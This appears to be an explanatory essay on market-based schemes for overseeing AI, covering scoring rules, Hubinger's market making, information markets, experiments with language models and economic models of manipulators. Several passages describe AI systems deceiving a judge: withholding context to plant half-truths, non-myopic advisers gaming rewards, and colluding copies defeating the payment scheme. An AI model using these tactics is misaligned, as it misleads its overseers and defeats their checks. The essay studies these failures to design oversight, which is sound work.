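# Whether market-based schemes for overseeing AI survive colluding or better-informed participants

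## How a market can pay for the truth, and what it means for one to fail

Market-based oversight is a family of proposals for supervising AI systems by rewarding honesty. AI systems bet on the answer to a question, trade contracts on it or sell information about it, and the payment rules are meant to earn an honest, well-informed participant more than a dishonest one. For a system in training, the payment is usually a score that training pushes it to raise, and the mathematics is the same as for money. The ideas come partly from prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event, and partly from scalable oversight, a research problem in AI safety.

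Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. For example, a software company might ask a model whether fifty thousand lines of new code contain a security hole when nobody on staff has time to verify the answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, treat this as a case of information asymmetry, in which whoever supplies the information knows more than whoever has to value it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, has this problem because it relies on people to rate the model's answers, and they can only rate what they understand. Researchers have proposed many remedies, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using one in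 production.

In the simplest arrangement, called consultancy, one supervisor listens to one adviser. It works badly when the adviser has reason to mislead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that when experiments assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the key evidence.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Several market schemes grew from this idea. In one, Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), one model predicts what a human will end up thinking while another tries to change the human's mind. In another, *From Competition to Coordination*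 (2025), language models trade claims instead of arguing before a judge.

### Paying one forecaster

Suppose a single forecaster is paid, once the truth comes out, according to the probability they gave to whatever happened, so that having said 0.8 earns 80 cents. This obvious rule encourages exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.8 chance of happening earns 68 cents on average by saying 0.8, but 80 cents on average by saying 1.

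A proper scoring rule is a payment for a stated probability that is highest on average when the probability is the speaker's real belief. One of the oldest is the quadratic rule. In the form that Chen and Vaughan (2010) use in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, with its scale set to one, a forecaster who gave probability p to the outcome that occurred receives

2p − (p² + (1 − p)²).

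The forecaster who believes 0.8 and reports it earns 0.92 if the event happens and −0.28 if it does not, for an average of 0.68. Reporting 0.9 earns 0.98 or −0.62, for an average of 0.66. Reporting certainty lowers the average to 0.60, and reporting 0.5 lowers it to 0.50. The honest report has the highest average, but small misreports lose little. The average loss is twice the square of the gap between report and belief, so misreporting by 0.1 loses only 0.02, and any outside reward larger than that makes the misreport profitable.

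The guarantee also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average payment. Someone who dislikes risk will report a probability closer to 50% than the one they believe, and someone who profits from the event in another way may not report honestly at all.

### From one forecaster to a market

An operator, the person or body that runs the market to learn the truth, could pay many forecasters separately in this way. But the total payment would grow with the number of forecasters, and the operator would be left with conflicting forecasts. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, avoids both problems with a market scoring rule. The market has a single current probability that anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the old one. Each participant therefore earns the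 amount by which they raise the score, or pays the amount by which they lower it.

The logarithmic version, LMSR for short, uses the logarithm of the probability as the score. Participants can treat it as an ordinary market in shares. For a question with two answers, the operator sells "yes" shares and "no" shares, and each share pays one dollar if its answer turns out to be right. A program acts as market maker: it always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. It keeps count of the shares outstanding, q₁ of "yes" and q₂ of "no", and computes a cost function

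C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

where b is a number that the operator picks in advance. A trader who buys shares pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of a very small quantity of "yes" is the rate at which C rises with q₁, which works out as

p₁ = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

The two prices always add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities. Taking logarithms of the price formula gives b ln p₁ = q₁ − C. Now, if the answer is "yes", a trader's profit is the number of "yes" shares bought minus the money paid, and that is exactly the change in q₁ − C. So the trader's profit when the event happens is

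b ln(new price / old price),

and the same formula with the prices of "no" applies when it doesn't.

With b at 100 and no shares sold, the price starts at 0.5. A trader who believes the chance is 0.8 buys "yes" shares until the price reaches 0.8, which takes about 139 shares and costs about 92 dollars. If the answer is "yes", the shares pay 139 dollars, for a profit of 47. If it is "no", the trader loses the 92. By the trader's own estimate, the expected profit is about 19 dollars, and stopping short of 0.8 or going beyond it would lower that.

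Then a second trader arrives who has seen something the first had not. This trader believes the chance is 0.6 and moves the price back down.

| | Pays if yes | Pays if no |
|---|---|---|
| First trader, 0.5 to 0.8 | +47 | −92 |
| Second trader, 0.8 to 0.6 | −29 | +69 |
| Both together | +18 | −22 |

The bottom row shows what one trader would have received for moving the price directly from 0.5 to 0.6. The intermediate terms cancel, so the operator's total payment depends only on the starting and final prices. The operator pays the most when the right answer's price starts at 0.5 and ends at 1, which costs b ln 2, or about 69 dollars here. With N possible answers starting at equal prices, the maximum is b ln N.

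The first trader was honest but stood to lose about 8 dollars on average if 0.6 was the better estimate. This isn't a flaw in the rule, since a trader whose 0.8 forecasts come true four times in five will make money over many questions. But traders don't earn money just by being honest, and the less informed ones may lose money on any given question.

A small b limits the operator's possible loss, but it also reduces the reward for finding new information and lets anyone with a little money move the price a lot. In an example from Wang and Yu's tutorial *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (2026), b is 1, and buying a single share moves the price from 0.50 to 0.73. At b = 100, the same purchase would move it to about 0.5025. Chen and Pennock (2010), in their survey *Designing Markets for Prediction*, call setting b "more art than science."

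The argument for honesty also applies only to a myopic participant, one that maximizes the payment for its current move and ignores later ones. A trader who expects to trade again might first push the price the wrong way, let others follow, and then profit from correcting the price.

### Who puts in the money

The subsidy is the money that the operator expects to lose in order to draw out information. Many markets have none. On an ordinary exchange, buyers trade with sellers, and whatever one side wins, the other loses.

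That difference determines whether a careful participant should trade at all. Say someone sells 100 "yes" shares at 50 cents to a buyer who knows the true chance is 0.8. The seller loses 30 dollars on average. A seller who thinks ahead will suspect that a keen buyer knows something, and the buyer will have the same suspicion about the seller. Chen and Pennock explain that, under Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem, rational traders who care only about average winnings and can win only from one another will never trade. A subsidy makes trading worthwhile because traders can then win money that no other trader has to lose. Noise traders, whose trades are unrelated to the true answer, also make trading worthwhile for everyone else by steadily losing money to them.

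On real exchanges, the money traders win comes largely from other participants. Frongillo and Waggoner observe in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* that prediction markets have made little practical use of automated market makers, despite extensive theory about them. Polymarket, which Wang and Yu list as the world leader by volume, matches buyers with sellers. Such exchanges therefore provide only indirect evidence about a market where an operator pays AI systems for information. A company overseeing its own models can supply a subsidy, but it will have more trouble finding a steady supply of noise traders unless it builds them itself.

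### Who decides what the bets pay

Settlement is the rule and the source that determine what each bet pays. So far, the source has been an outside fact, namely whether the hurricane arrived. Some questions about AI systems can be settled this way, such as whether a program will crash on a certain input. Many important questions can't be, or can't be settled in time. For example, nobody can look up whether a research plan is safe. When no outside fact is available, payments depend on the opinion of a person or model, called the judge.

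The algebra above still holds when a judge settles the market, but a proper scoring rule now leads participants to state their real belief about what the judge will decide. If a trader is 70 percent sure that the judge will pass some code, the most profitable price for "safe" is 0.7, even if the trader is also 90 percent sure that the code is unsafe.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which the seller tells no lies. A buyer thinks an event has a chance of 0.1. The seller holds two pieces of information. The first alone would raise the buyer's estimate to 0.4, but both would raise it only to 0.2, because the second is context that weakens the first. A buyer who pays according to how valuable the information looks on inspection will pay more for the first piece alone. So the seller withholds the context, and the buyer ends up at 0.4, further from the best available estimate of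 0.2 than before the purchase.

A middle course uses neither an outside fact nor a separate judge. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), participants report one after another, and the market ends at random, with a fixed chance after each report. The last report stands in for the truth, because whoever makes it has seen all the earlier ones and so has more information. Everyone but the final few participants is scored on how much their report improved on the previous one, measured against the last report. The final few receive a flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that it is each participant's best strategy if the others are honest too. The proof assumes that participants start from the same prior beliefs and that their private information is independent given the true answer. Copies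 of a single AI model would fit the second condition poorly, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### What can go wrong

The reason for having a market is to draw on participants who know more than everyone else, but they can also harm it indirectly. Less-informed participants tend to lose to them and may withdraw, a problem economists call adverse selection. Where a judge settles the bets, better-informed participants can also choose what the judge sees.

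A manipulator gains from the price or the verdict itself, apart from any winnings on the bets. Examples would be a model whose code ships only if the market's verdict is that it is safe, and the programmer in Chen and Pennock's survey who bets on a delivery date and then changes the date. Under the logarithmic rule, a participant who privately thinks the chance is 0.5 but pushes the price to 0.8 loses about 22 dollars on average at b = 100, and about 2 at b = 10. Anyone who stands to gain more than that will find it worthwhile to push the price, at least until somebody trades against it. And if the judge sees the market price and follows it, the manipulator instead collects the 47 dollars that a correct forecast earns at b = 100.

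Participants can also form a coalition, a group that coordinates its reports or trades and can share the proceeds. In a single logarithmic market settled by an outside fact, Hanson's accounting protects the operator's budget, since all the traders together can take no more than one trader could by moving the price from its first value to its last. But a coalition that holds all the relevant information can still withhold it, so the price may not reflect it. Schemes that pay each participant separately lack this budget protection, and some of them permit arbitrage from collusion, a coordinated misreport that raises the coalition's total payment whatever the outcome.

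### Three tests, and four positions

Whether a scheme has failed depends on what one wanted from it, and three tests are worth keeping apart.

One test is whether the price is accurate, meaning close to the probability that all the participants' information together would justify. It has to be accurate even when participants are trying to profit by lying. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the AI system says. With today's mostly truthful models, this protocol would be very accurate but provide no oversight. The paper proposes measuring instead how much better a system scores when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. If the judge gives a truthful system's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying system's answer 0.6, the advantage of truth is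 ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29.

The operator's cost also matters. Chen and Pennock point out that a prediction market, unlike most businesses, may reasonably run at a loss, because the operator is buying information. The loss still has to be bounded, and the operator has to get information in return.

The last test is whether honest participants expect to gain by taking part. The logarithmic rule easily passes in theory, since a participant who agrees with the current price can leave it alone and lose nothing. But finding things out takes effort or computing time, and a participant whose information is already reflected in the price gets no reward for it. A market that fails this test can still pass the other two for a while, with honest participants bearing the losses, until too few of them remain.

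There are four positions on whether markets can pass these tests. The first is that well-designed markets among AI systems can bring out truths the supervisor could not have found alone. The second is that manipulators and better-informed traders make the price more accurate, because the money they risk attracts others to correct it. The third is that honest participants who keep losing to better-informed ones will leave, taking their information with them. The fourth is that participants can collude to defeat the payment scheme, so the operator pays without getting the truth.

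## The case that markets among AI systems can bring out the truth

Advocates argue that a trader who knows a reason why a price is wrong can make money by acting on it, so a price that nobody can profitably move already reflects every such reason. If the traders are AI systems and the reasons are arguments, a supervisor could read the price and skip most of the arguments. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger turned this idea into a training procedure in *AI safety via market making*, and later theoretical and experimental work has built on it.

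### A market in a person's final opinion

The procedure needs two models and a human. M, the model that the operator wants to use in the end, predicts what the human will think about a question once all the arguments are in. Adv, short for adversary, writes the arguments. For a yes-or-no question, training runs as follows:

1. M states the probability that the human will finally answer yes.
2. Adv looks at the question, the arguments so far and M's predictions, and adds whatever argument will move M furthest from its current prediction.
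3. M predicts again with the new argument in view. The loop repeats until M's predictions stop changing or the rounds run out.
4. The human reads everything Adv wrote and gives a final probability, h.

Each model then receives a loss for each round, which is a number that training pushes down. If pₜ is M's prediction in round t, the two losses are

M's loss = −h ln pₜ − (1 − h) ln(1 − pₜ)

Adv's loss = −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|.

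M's loss is the logarithmic scoring rule with the human's final opinion, h, in place of an outside fact. It is lowest when M's prediction, pₜ, equals h. If h is 0.2, predicting 0.7 gives a loss of about 1.03, and predicting 0.2 gives about 0.50. Because every round is scored against the same h, M does best by predicting the human's final view in the first round, before Adv has written anything.

Adv gains from any change in M's prediction, up or down. An argument that moves M from 0.7 to 0.3 gains Adv 0.4, and an argument already reflected in M's prediction gains it nothing. Adv's loss doesn't depend on whether its argument is true. If M is at 0.5 and the right answer is yes, a sound argument that moves M to 0.8 gains Adv as much as a false one that moves M to 0.2. Any advantage for truth must therefore come from M, which should learn to ignore a false argument because it predicts that a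 later argument will change the human's mind back.

After training, the operator keeps M and discards Adv. Hubinger expects Adv to be of little use by then, because M keeps learning to anticipate Adv's arguments. The same procedure works for open questions if M assigns a probability to each final answer the human might write.

The name comes from an analogy to a market where "yes" shares trade at a price p, and a trader with a small budget can do something that changes the true chance of "yes" to a. If a is higher than p, the trader buys "yes" and makes an average of (a − p)/p per dollar. If a is lower, the trader buys "no" and makes an average of (p − a)/(1 − p). At a price of 0.5, raising the chance to 0.8 earns an average of 60 cents per dollar. The trader therefore looks for the action that moves the chance as far from the price as possible. Hubinger reasons that if the price stays put,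 it is approximately the chance of "yes" after all such actions, even though nobody has carried them out.

If the actions are arguments and the chance is the human's final opinion, a stable prediction from M approximates what the human would believe after hearing every argument Adv could make. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) classes the scheme as a variant of debate, and Hubinger expects it to find a slightly better answer than debate. Two debaters show the human the best case for two positions, whereas Adv can argue for any position and change sides between rounds.

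Hubinger also borrows a defense against lying from work on debate. Each argument comes with a saved copy of Adv from when it wrote that argument, and in later rounds Adv can question this copy or inspect its internal workings. If an early argument was a lie, exposing it should swing M's prediction back, which earns Adv a large reward. M should then learn that such lies get exposed, and stop changing its prediction in response to them. All this depends on having tools for reading a model's internals that are good enough to catch the lie, and on Adv being myopic, since an Adv that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces to collect more reward.

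This scheme looks good for the operator on two of the three tests. The human reads transcripts only during training, so the finished M can answer new questions without further human review. Losses can't drive out an honest participant, because Adv's reward never falls below zero. The third test, accuracy, is harder to meet because M's stable prediction is about the human's opinion, and Hubinger accepts that the human may find some false arguments more convincing than any true ones. In that case the market would settle firmly on the wrong answer.

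### How much a short transcript can prove

One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that market making is much weaker than debate because a person can read only so many arguments. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, whereas in market making the human has to work out the right answer from whatever Adv has written.

The commenter based the objection on complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, as with a completed sudoku. PSPACE, which most researchers believe is larger, contains the problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues had shown that a judge who can do only quick calculations can still decide any problem in PSPACE with the help of a perfectly played debate. The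 commenter thought that market making would let the judge decide only problems in NP, because the whole proof has to fit into the transcript.

Adding up a long list shows how debate and market making differ. Say the list has 1,024 numbers, and the human can check only the addition of two numbers at a time. In a debate, one side states the total and the sum of each half. If the total is wrong, either the final addition is wrong, which the human can see, or one of the half sums is. The opponent points to the wrong half sum, and the debate moves to that half. After ten such steps, it reaches a single number that the human can look up. In market making, the human has no reason to take Adv's word for the sum of half the list, so the transcript needs all 1,023 additions.

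Hubinger replied that the shortcut does work if Adv may cite M's own predictions as evidence. Let the human listen to only two kinds of argument:

- For a list with one number, Adv may say that the sum is that number.
- For a longer list, Adv may say that the sum is z because M gives x for the first half, M gives y for the second half, and x + y = z.

The human can check either kind of argument quickly. If M is wrong about a list with one number, Adv can exploit the error with the first kind, so a fully trained M gets these lists right. Suppose M is also right about all lists shorter than some length. For a list of that length, M's answers for the two halves are right, and the only argument the human will accept leads to the correct total. M therefore has to give the correct total straight away or lose to Adv. By induction, M is right about lists of any length, and one short argument is enough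 each time. Hubinger thought the same method would extend to every problem that a computer can solve, which is far more than anyone had then proved for debate.

The critic replied that the human is now trusting outputs they cannot verify. That is safe for sums, because each claim rests on claims about shorter lists until it reaches something the human can check. In other subjects, arguments are not guaranteed to end this way and can be circular. Adv might justify "8 − 5 = 2" by pointing out that M gives 8 for 2 + 5, and justify "2 + 5 = 8" by pointing out that M gives 2 for 8 − 5. A person who can check the algebra but not the totals will accept both steps. In debate, the transcript shows the whole chain of reasons, so an opponent can at least point out a short circle.

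Another commenter defended the inductive strategy, arguing that the human only has to find the argument from simpler cases more convincing than its rivals. That is reasonable for anyone who knows that a half-trained M is more reliable on easy questions, and correct answers would then spread during training from small cases to large ones. But the commenter granted that many subjects have no obvious "simpler case", and the critic said this had been the main point all along. This is a serious limit for oversight because, while a list of numbers can be split in half, nobody knows how to break the question of whether a research plan is safe into smaller questions of the same kind until they are simple enough for a person to check.

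The critic also worried that M's predictions might never settle. For example, Adv could present an argument that two of a hundred numbers, picked at random, were 20 and 30, so the total is about 2,500. In fact, 20 and 30 were among the largest, and the total is about 1,000. Adv benefits from making this argument if it shifts the human's estimate even slightly. Hubinger answered that a later argument could correct the error, and that M would learn to ignore the temporary shift because it predicts only the human's final estimate. The critic replied that this is true only if the transcript also has room for the correction.

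The proofs also describe M after perfect training, when it has no exploitable mistakes left. A commenter asked what happens before then, when M is right only some of the time. Small error rates add up over long chains of answers. If each of the 1,023 additions behind a total independently had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and errors never cancelled, the total would be right only 36 percent of the time. The human would then be rewarding M for agreeing with its own mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises the same complaint about scalable oversight as a whole. The field's theorems establish that a judge could recognize a correct answer, but not that training on the judge's verdicts produces a model that gives correct answers. Hubinger and the critic both wanted to see experiments.

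### Paying for what each piece of information adds

Market making, at least in its simple form, predicts what probability a person will end up with. Supervisors often need something else, such as a choice between three designs. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's marginal value mechanism extends the idea to decisions of any kind.

The operator runs many copies of one AI model, all with the same knowledge. The first copy gives the human a piece of information that bears on the decision. The second may add a piece that bears on the decision or on how far to believe the first, and so on, until a copy judges that anything it could add would earn less than silence. After each piece, the operator notes which action the human would now take. Call this action aₙ after the nth piece, let U(a) be how well action a would really turn out for the human, and let cₙ be the cost of the nth piece. Copy n receives

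Rₙ = E[U(aₙ) − U(aₙ₋₁) − cₙ | everything revealed by the end].

Each copy's reward is the improvement its information made to the human's decision, minus the cost. The human estimates that improvement only at the end. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate actions cancel, as the intermediate prices do in Hanson's market, leaving the improvement from the human's original decision to the final one, minus the costs.

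The delay is what discourages half-truths. Recall the seller who could move a buyer from 0.1 to 0.4 with one piece of information, when a second piece of context would bring the estimate down to 0.2. Suppose that the buyer's decision is which probability to state, that the logarithmic rule scores it, and that information costs nothing. The rewards then work out like this:

| First copy reveals | Second copy adds | First copy earns | Second copy earns |
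|---|---|---|---|
| The first piece alone | Nothing | 0.31 | 0 |
| The first piece alone | The context | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both pieces | Nothing | 0.04 | 0 |

The first copy would earn the most by telling the half-truth if nobody could reply. But the second copy has the same knowledge and can earn 0.09 by supplying the context, which leaves the first copy with a loss. The first copy therefore does better by revealing both pieces at the start.

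Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call such information inextensible. A statement is inextensible if no later copy can profit by replying to it, or if every profitable reply would itself attract a profitable answer that leaves nothing more worth adding. The definition allows any number of replies, and it resembles the idea of an irrefutable opening argument in debate. In the example, the two pieces of information are inextensible together, but the first alone is not.

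Their theorem concerns the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every copy makes its best move given how the later copies would respond. The first copy reveals whichever inextensible thing looks most valuable to the human, and all the others stay silent. This is the counterpart of Hubinger's stable price. The human reads one message, and the silence that follows is evidence that the other copies had no profitable objection.

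The theorem assumes a human judge who draws exactly the right conclusion from everything an AI says, including from the fact that the AI chose to say it. Real judges don't, and persuasive falsehoods are dangerous because people draw the wrong conclusions from them. Even with an ideal judge, the winning message is the one that looks best among those that survive challenge, which may not be the best one given everything the AI knows. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that the two differ when a good answer takes a lot of effort to defend. They also warn that a fixed group of copies could collude to raise their total reward, so their design always lets another copy join.

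The same paper has a second scheme, for information that sellers already hold. Buyers can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. An earlier design, the Information Bazaar, gets around this by having a language model inspect the information and decide what to buy. But a half-truth can mislead the model, just as it can mislead a person. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore let the model buy information about the information on offer, then information about that, to whatever depth the buyer sets in advance.

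The model has to keep what it learns at the deeper levels available for the final decision. In the paper's example, a buyer is choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. Sellers offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and at the next level another seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the inspecting model uses this last fact only to choose among the other offers, the buyer settles for rice. If it also passes the fact on, the buyer boils the legumes, which is the best choice. The paper proves that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well with the version that passes facts on as with any other that uses only purchased information. The theorem is about the buyer's choice among offers and doesn't guarantee that sellers will offer the facts that matter. A working server for such a market exists,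 and its suggested uses include question-and-answer sites and fact-checking.

### Tests with language models

Experiments so far are much more limited than the theory. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) built a small version for a course project and showed that openly available language models could play both roles. This version had no training step, and Holmes did not measure whether the answers improved.

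*From Competition to Coordination* compared the accuracy of M's first answer with that of its last answer after an exchange with the trader, Hubinger's Adv. The same model played both roles. M gave an answer with its reasoning and a probability, the trader wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as far as possible, and M answered again. The exchange stopped after M had made ten judgments, or earlier if its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another.

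They ran sixteen models from three families on five sets of questions with known answers. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, Scruples takes everyday moral dilemmas from online forums, CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests general knowledge, and two parts of a collection called ETHICS test moral common sense and ideas of justice. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
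|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around the averages. Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model gained between 11 and 18 points on every question set, and Llama's largest model gained 17 on TruthfulQA. But accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each got worse on four of the five sets. Middle-sized models tended to gain the most. The researchers suggest that the smallest models can't follow the exchange well, and that the largest already answer so many questions correctly that they have little room to improve. They also report accuracy up to 8 points higher than with debate, although in some configurations debate produced a larger gain over its own starting point.

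These results are encouraging, but they test something narrower than Hubinger's proposal. The baseline is M's first answer, so some of the gain may come simply from thinking about the question several times. The trader also had no information that M lacked, whereas oversight matters most when one side knows more. The stopping rule is loose too, since it counts successive probabilities of 0.45, 0.52 and 0.60 as settled even though the answer has just changed from no to yes.

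Most importantly, the researchers prompted the models to play their roles and did not train or reward them for doing so well. M had never learned to predict a human's final opinion or to discount arguments that would later be refuted, and in Hubinger's scheme, only that learning gives truth an advantage. *From Competition to Coordination* also assumes that both sides act in good faith and leaves deceptive traders for later work. No published experiment seems to have trained both models on their losses, as the proposal requires.

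Better accuracy also wouldn't show that a scheme restrains a dishonest model. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose instead measuring the advantage of truth, which they call the agent score difference. It compares two separate runs of a scheme, so the judge's two probabilities needn't add up to one. If the judge gives a defended truth 0.6 and a defended lie 0.7, the difference between their natural logarithms is about −0.15, and a system that wants the judge's agreement does better by lying.

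Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the debaters, some of which had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate gave truth the largest advantage of the schemes they tested. Consultancy did worse than a baseline in which the judge answers alone and the system earns a reward for agreeing. In debate, truth's advantage tended to be larger when the debaters were more persuasive, which is encouraging for schemes that set AI systems against each other. Consultancy showed no such relation. The experiment was small, and the models lied on the researchers' instructions.

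They list market making among the rival schemes but did not test it. Their measure would need some adapting, because Adv has no fixed side to defend. One could compare Adv's reward for arguments that lead toward the truth with its reward for arguments that lead away from it. This comparison would work only after M has been trained, because before then M's prediction may move as far for a persuasive lie as for a sound argument.

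## The case that manipulators and informed traders improve the price

Hubinger's scheme and similar ones are meant to make lying unprofitable. In older work, economists accept that some traders will push the price for their own ends, and argue that the money these traders lose can pay others to find out the truth.

### One informed trader among noise traders

The argument builds on the model in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985). In the model's simplest form, trading happens once. One informed trader knows what a contract will be worth, and noise traders buy or sell at random. A market maker sees the total of the orders but not who placed them, and sets the price at the best estimate of the contract's value given that total. Hanson's market maker, by contrast, sets prices without inferring who is trading.

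Say a contract pays one dollar for every bug that users report in a new program during its first year. People expect 50 bugs, with a standard deviation of 10. The noise traders' combined order averages zero, with a standard deviation of 100 contracts. One trader has tested the program and knows the number will be 60.

This trader would like to buy a huge number of contracts at 50 dollars, but large orders raise the price. If each contract ordered raises it by λ dollars, an order for x contracts earns an average of

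x(v − p₀ − λx),

where v is the true value and p₀ is the value people expected beforehand. The best order is x = (v − p₀)/(2λ). The market maker's choice of λ depends in turn on how the informed trader behaves. If informed orders are large compared with the noise, a big total is strong evidence and λ should be high, but a high λ makes the informed trader order less. Kyle proves that the two choices fit together at only one value (assuming that orders and prices follow straight-line rules):

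λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ),

where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the value and σᵤ that of the noise traders' order. Here λ is 10/200, or 5 cents per contract. The informed trader orders 100 contracts, which raises the price to 55 on average, and makes 5 dollars on each. Ordering 200 would raise the price to 60 and earn nothing.

Averaged over everything the tests might have shown, the informed trader's profit is σᵥσᵤ/2, or 500 dollars. The noise traders lose that amount and the market maker breaks even. Seeing the total order cuts the variance of the market maker's estimate (the square of its standard deviation) from 100 to 50, so half the uncertainty is gone. The surprising part is that this share stays the same however much noise there is:

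| Standard deviation of noise orders | Price change per contract | Informed order if the value is 60 | Informed trader's average profit | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.10 | 50 | $250 | half |
| 100 | $0.05 | 100 | $500 | half |
| 200 | $0.025 | 200 | $1,000 | half |

Noise hides the informed trader's order, so when the noise doubles, the informed trader doubles the order, and the combined orders are exactly as informative as before.

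Real markets seem to have this mix of traders. Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, looked for traders who pushed the price back toward where they had last left it, as Kyle's informed trader would. In an 18-month market on world events and four markets on whether scientific experiments would replicate, larger trades by these people made prices better predictors, while larger trades by everyone else made them worse.

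### Adding a manipulator

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) adds a manipulator with a target price to a Kyle-style market. Besides its trading gains or losses, the manipulator bears a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the actual price and its target, so missing by $4 is four times as bad as missing by $2. The other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and how much it varies.

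They find that the average target has no effect on prices. Suppose the program's vendor wants people to expect few bugs, and the market maker expects it to sell 300 contracts. The market maker adds 300 back to the total before setting the price, so if the vendor sells exactly 300, the price doesn't move. But the vendor can't stop selling, because the market maker would treat the missing sales as 300 contracts' worth of buying and raise the price.

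The vendor will rarely sell exactly the 300 contracts other traders expect, because they don't know how badly it wants a low price. Suppose the unpredictable part of its order has a standard deviation of 173 contracts. Combined with the noise traders' 100, the total standard deviation is 200, since the variances add (30,000 + 10,000 = 40,000). According to the table, λ is now 2.5 cents. A vendor that sells 400 contracts therefore lowers the price by $2.50, and one that sells only 200 raises it by the same amount.

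In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson responds to the worry that coal and oil companies would distort a market on climate change. He grants that a particular trade can distort the price, but argues that when people know manipulators may be present, the price is more accurate on average across all the things manipulators might want.

The reason is that the informed trader's profit has doubled to 1,000 dollars. The vendor loses 750 of that and the noise traders lose 250, half of what they lost before. But the price is no more accurate, because a single informed trader removes half the uncertainty at any level of noise. Any improvement has to come from people who would not have investigated without the extra profit, so Hanson and Oprea let traders choose how much effort to put into becoming informed.

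Suppose testing the program costs 400 dollars and reveals its true value. In Kyle's model with n informed traders, 1/(n + 1) of the uncertainty about that value remains after trading, and each informed trader earns an average of σᵥσᵤ/((n + 1)√n) before paying for the test.

| Informed traders | Uncertainty left | Profit each without the vendor | Profit each with the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $500 | $1,000 |
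| 2 | 1/3 | $236 | $471 |
| 3 | 1/4 | $144 | $289 |

Adding the vendor to the market raises the number of traders who can recover the 400 dollars from one to two and cuts the remaining uncertainty from a half to a third.

This fits an older result by Grossman and Stiglitz, which *ForesightFlow* (2026) applies to prediction markets. Prices can't be perfectly informative when information is costly, because if they were, nobody could earn back the cost of finding it. A manipulator who loses money to traders who investigate can therefore help an operator with no noise traders and a limited subsidy, since those losses help cover the cost of investigating.

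### What has to be true for this to work

The post on Overcoming Bias calls manipulators "in essence noise traders" because their trades are uncorrelated with the value of the contract. This is plausible for a coal company with a fixed agenda, but less plausible for a vendor that knows about its own bugs and sells more contracts the more bugs it has to hide.

*Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2014) extends Kyle's model to orders that depend on the true value. In an extreme example, the supposedly random orders run exactly opposite to the value. In the bug market, this would mean that when the true number is 60, the vendor sells 100 contracts and the informed trader's best response is to buy 100. The two orders cancel, as they do for every other possible number of bugs, so the market maker learns nothing and the price stays at 50, even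 though both traders know the answer and trade heavily on it. With a milder correlation of −0.5 between the supposedly random orders and the value, the paper's formulas imply that trading removes 36 percent of the uncertainty instead of 50 percent.

Lambert and colleagues prove that as the number of informed traders grows, prices come to reflect all the available information if uninformed orders are unrelated or positively related to the asset's value. If the relation is negative, prices reflect everything except the information in those orders. A vendor's lies therefore do little harm when many other people can find the bugs, but anything that only the vendor knows stays hidden.

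So it matters that others can become informed at a reasonable cost. A commenter on Hanson's post asked about an insider with data that nobody else could find through research. If ordinary research suggests 65 percent and the insider's data suggest 64, the commenter asked, how can the insider move the price to 64 when a manipulator can't move it to 66? A short reply pointed back to the difference between a single trade and the average. In Kyle's model, the market maker can't tell an insider's order from a manipulator's, so orders of equal size move the price equally far.

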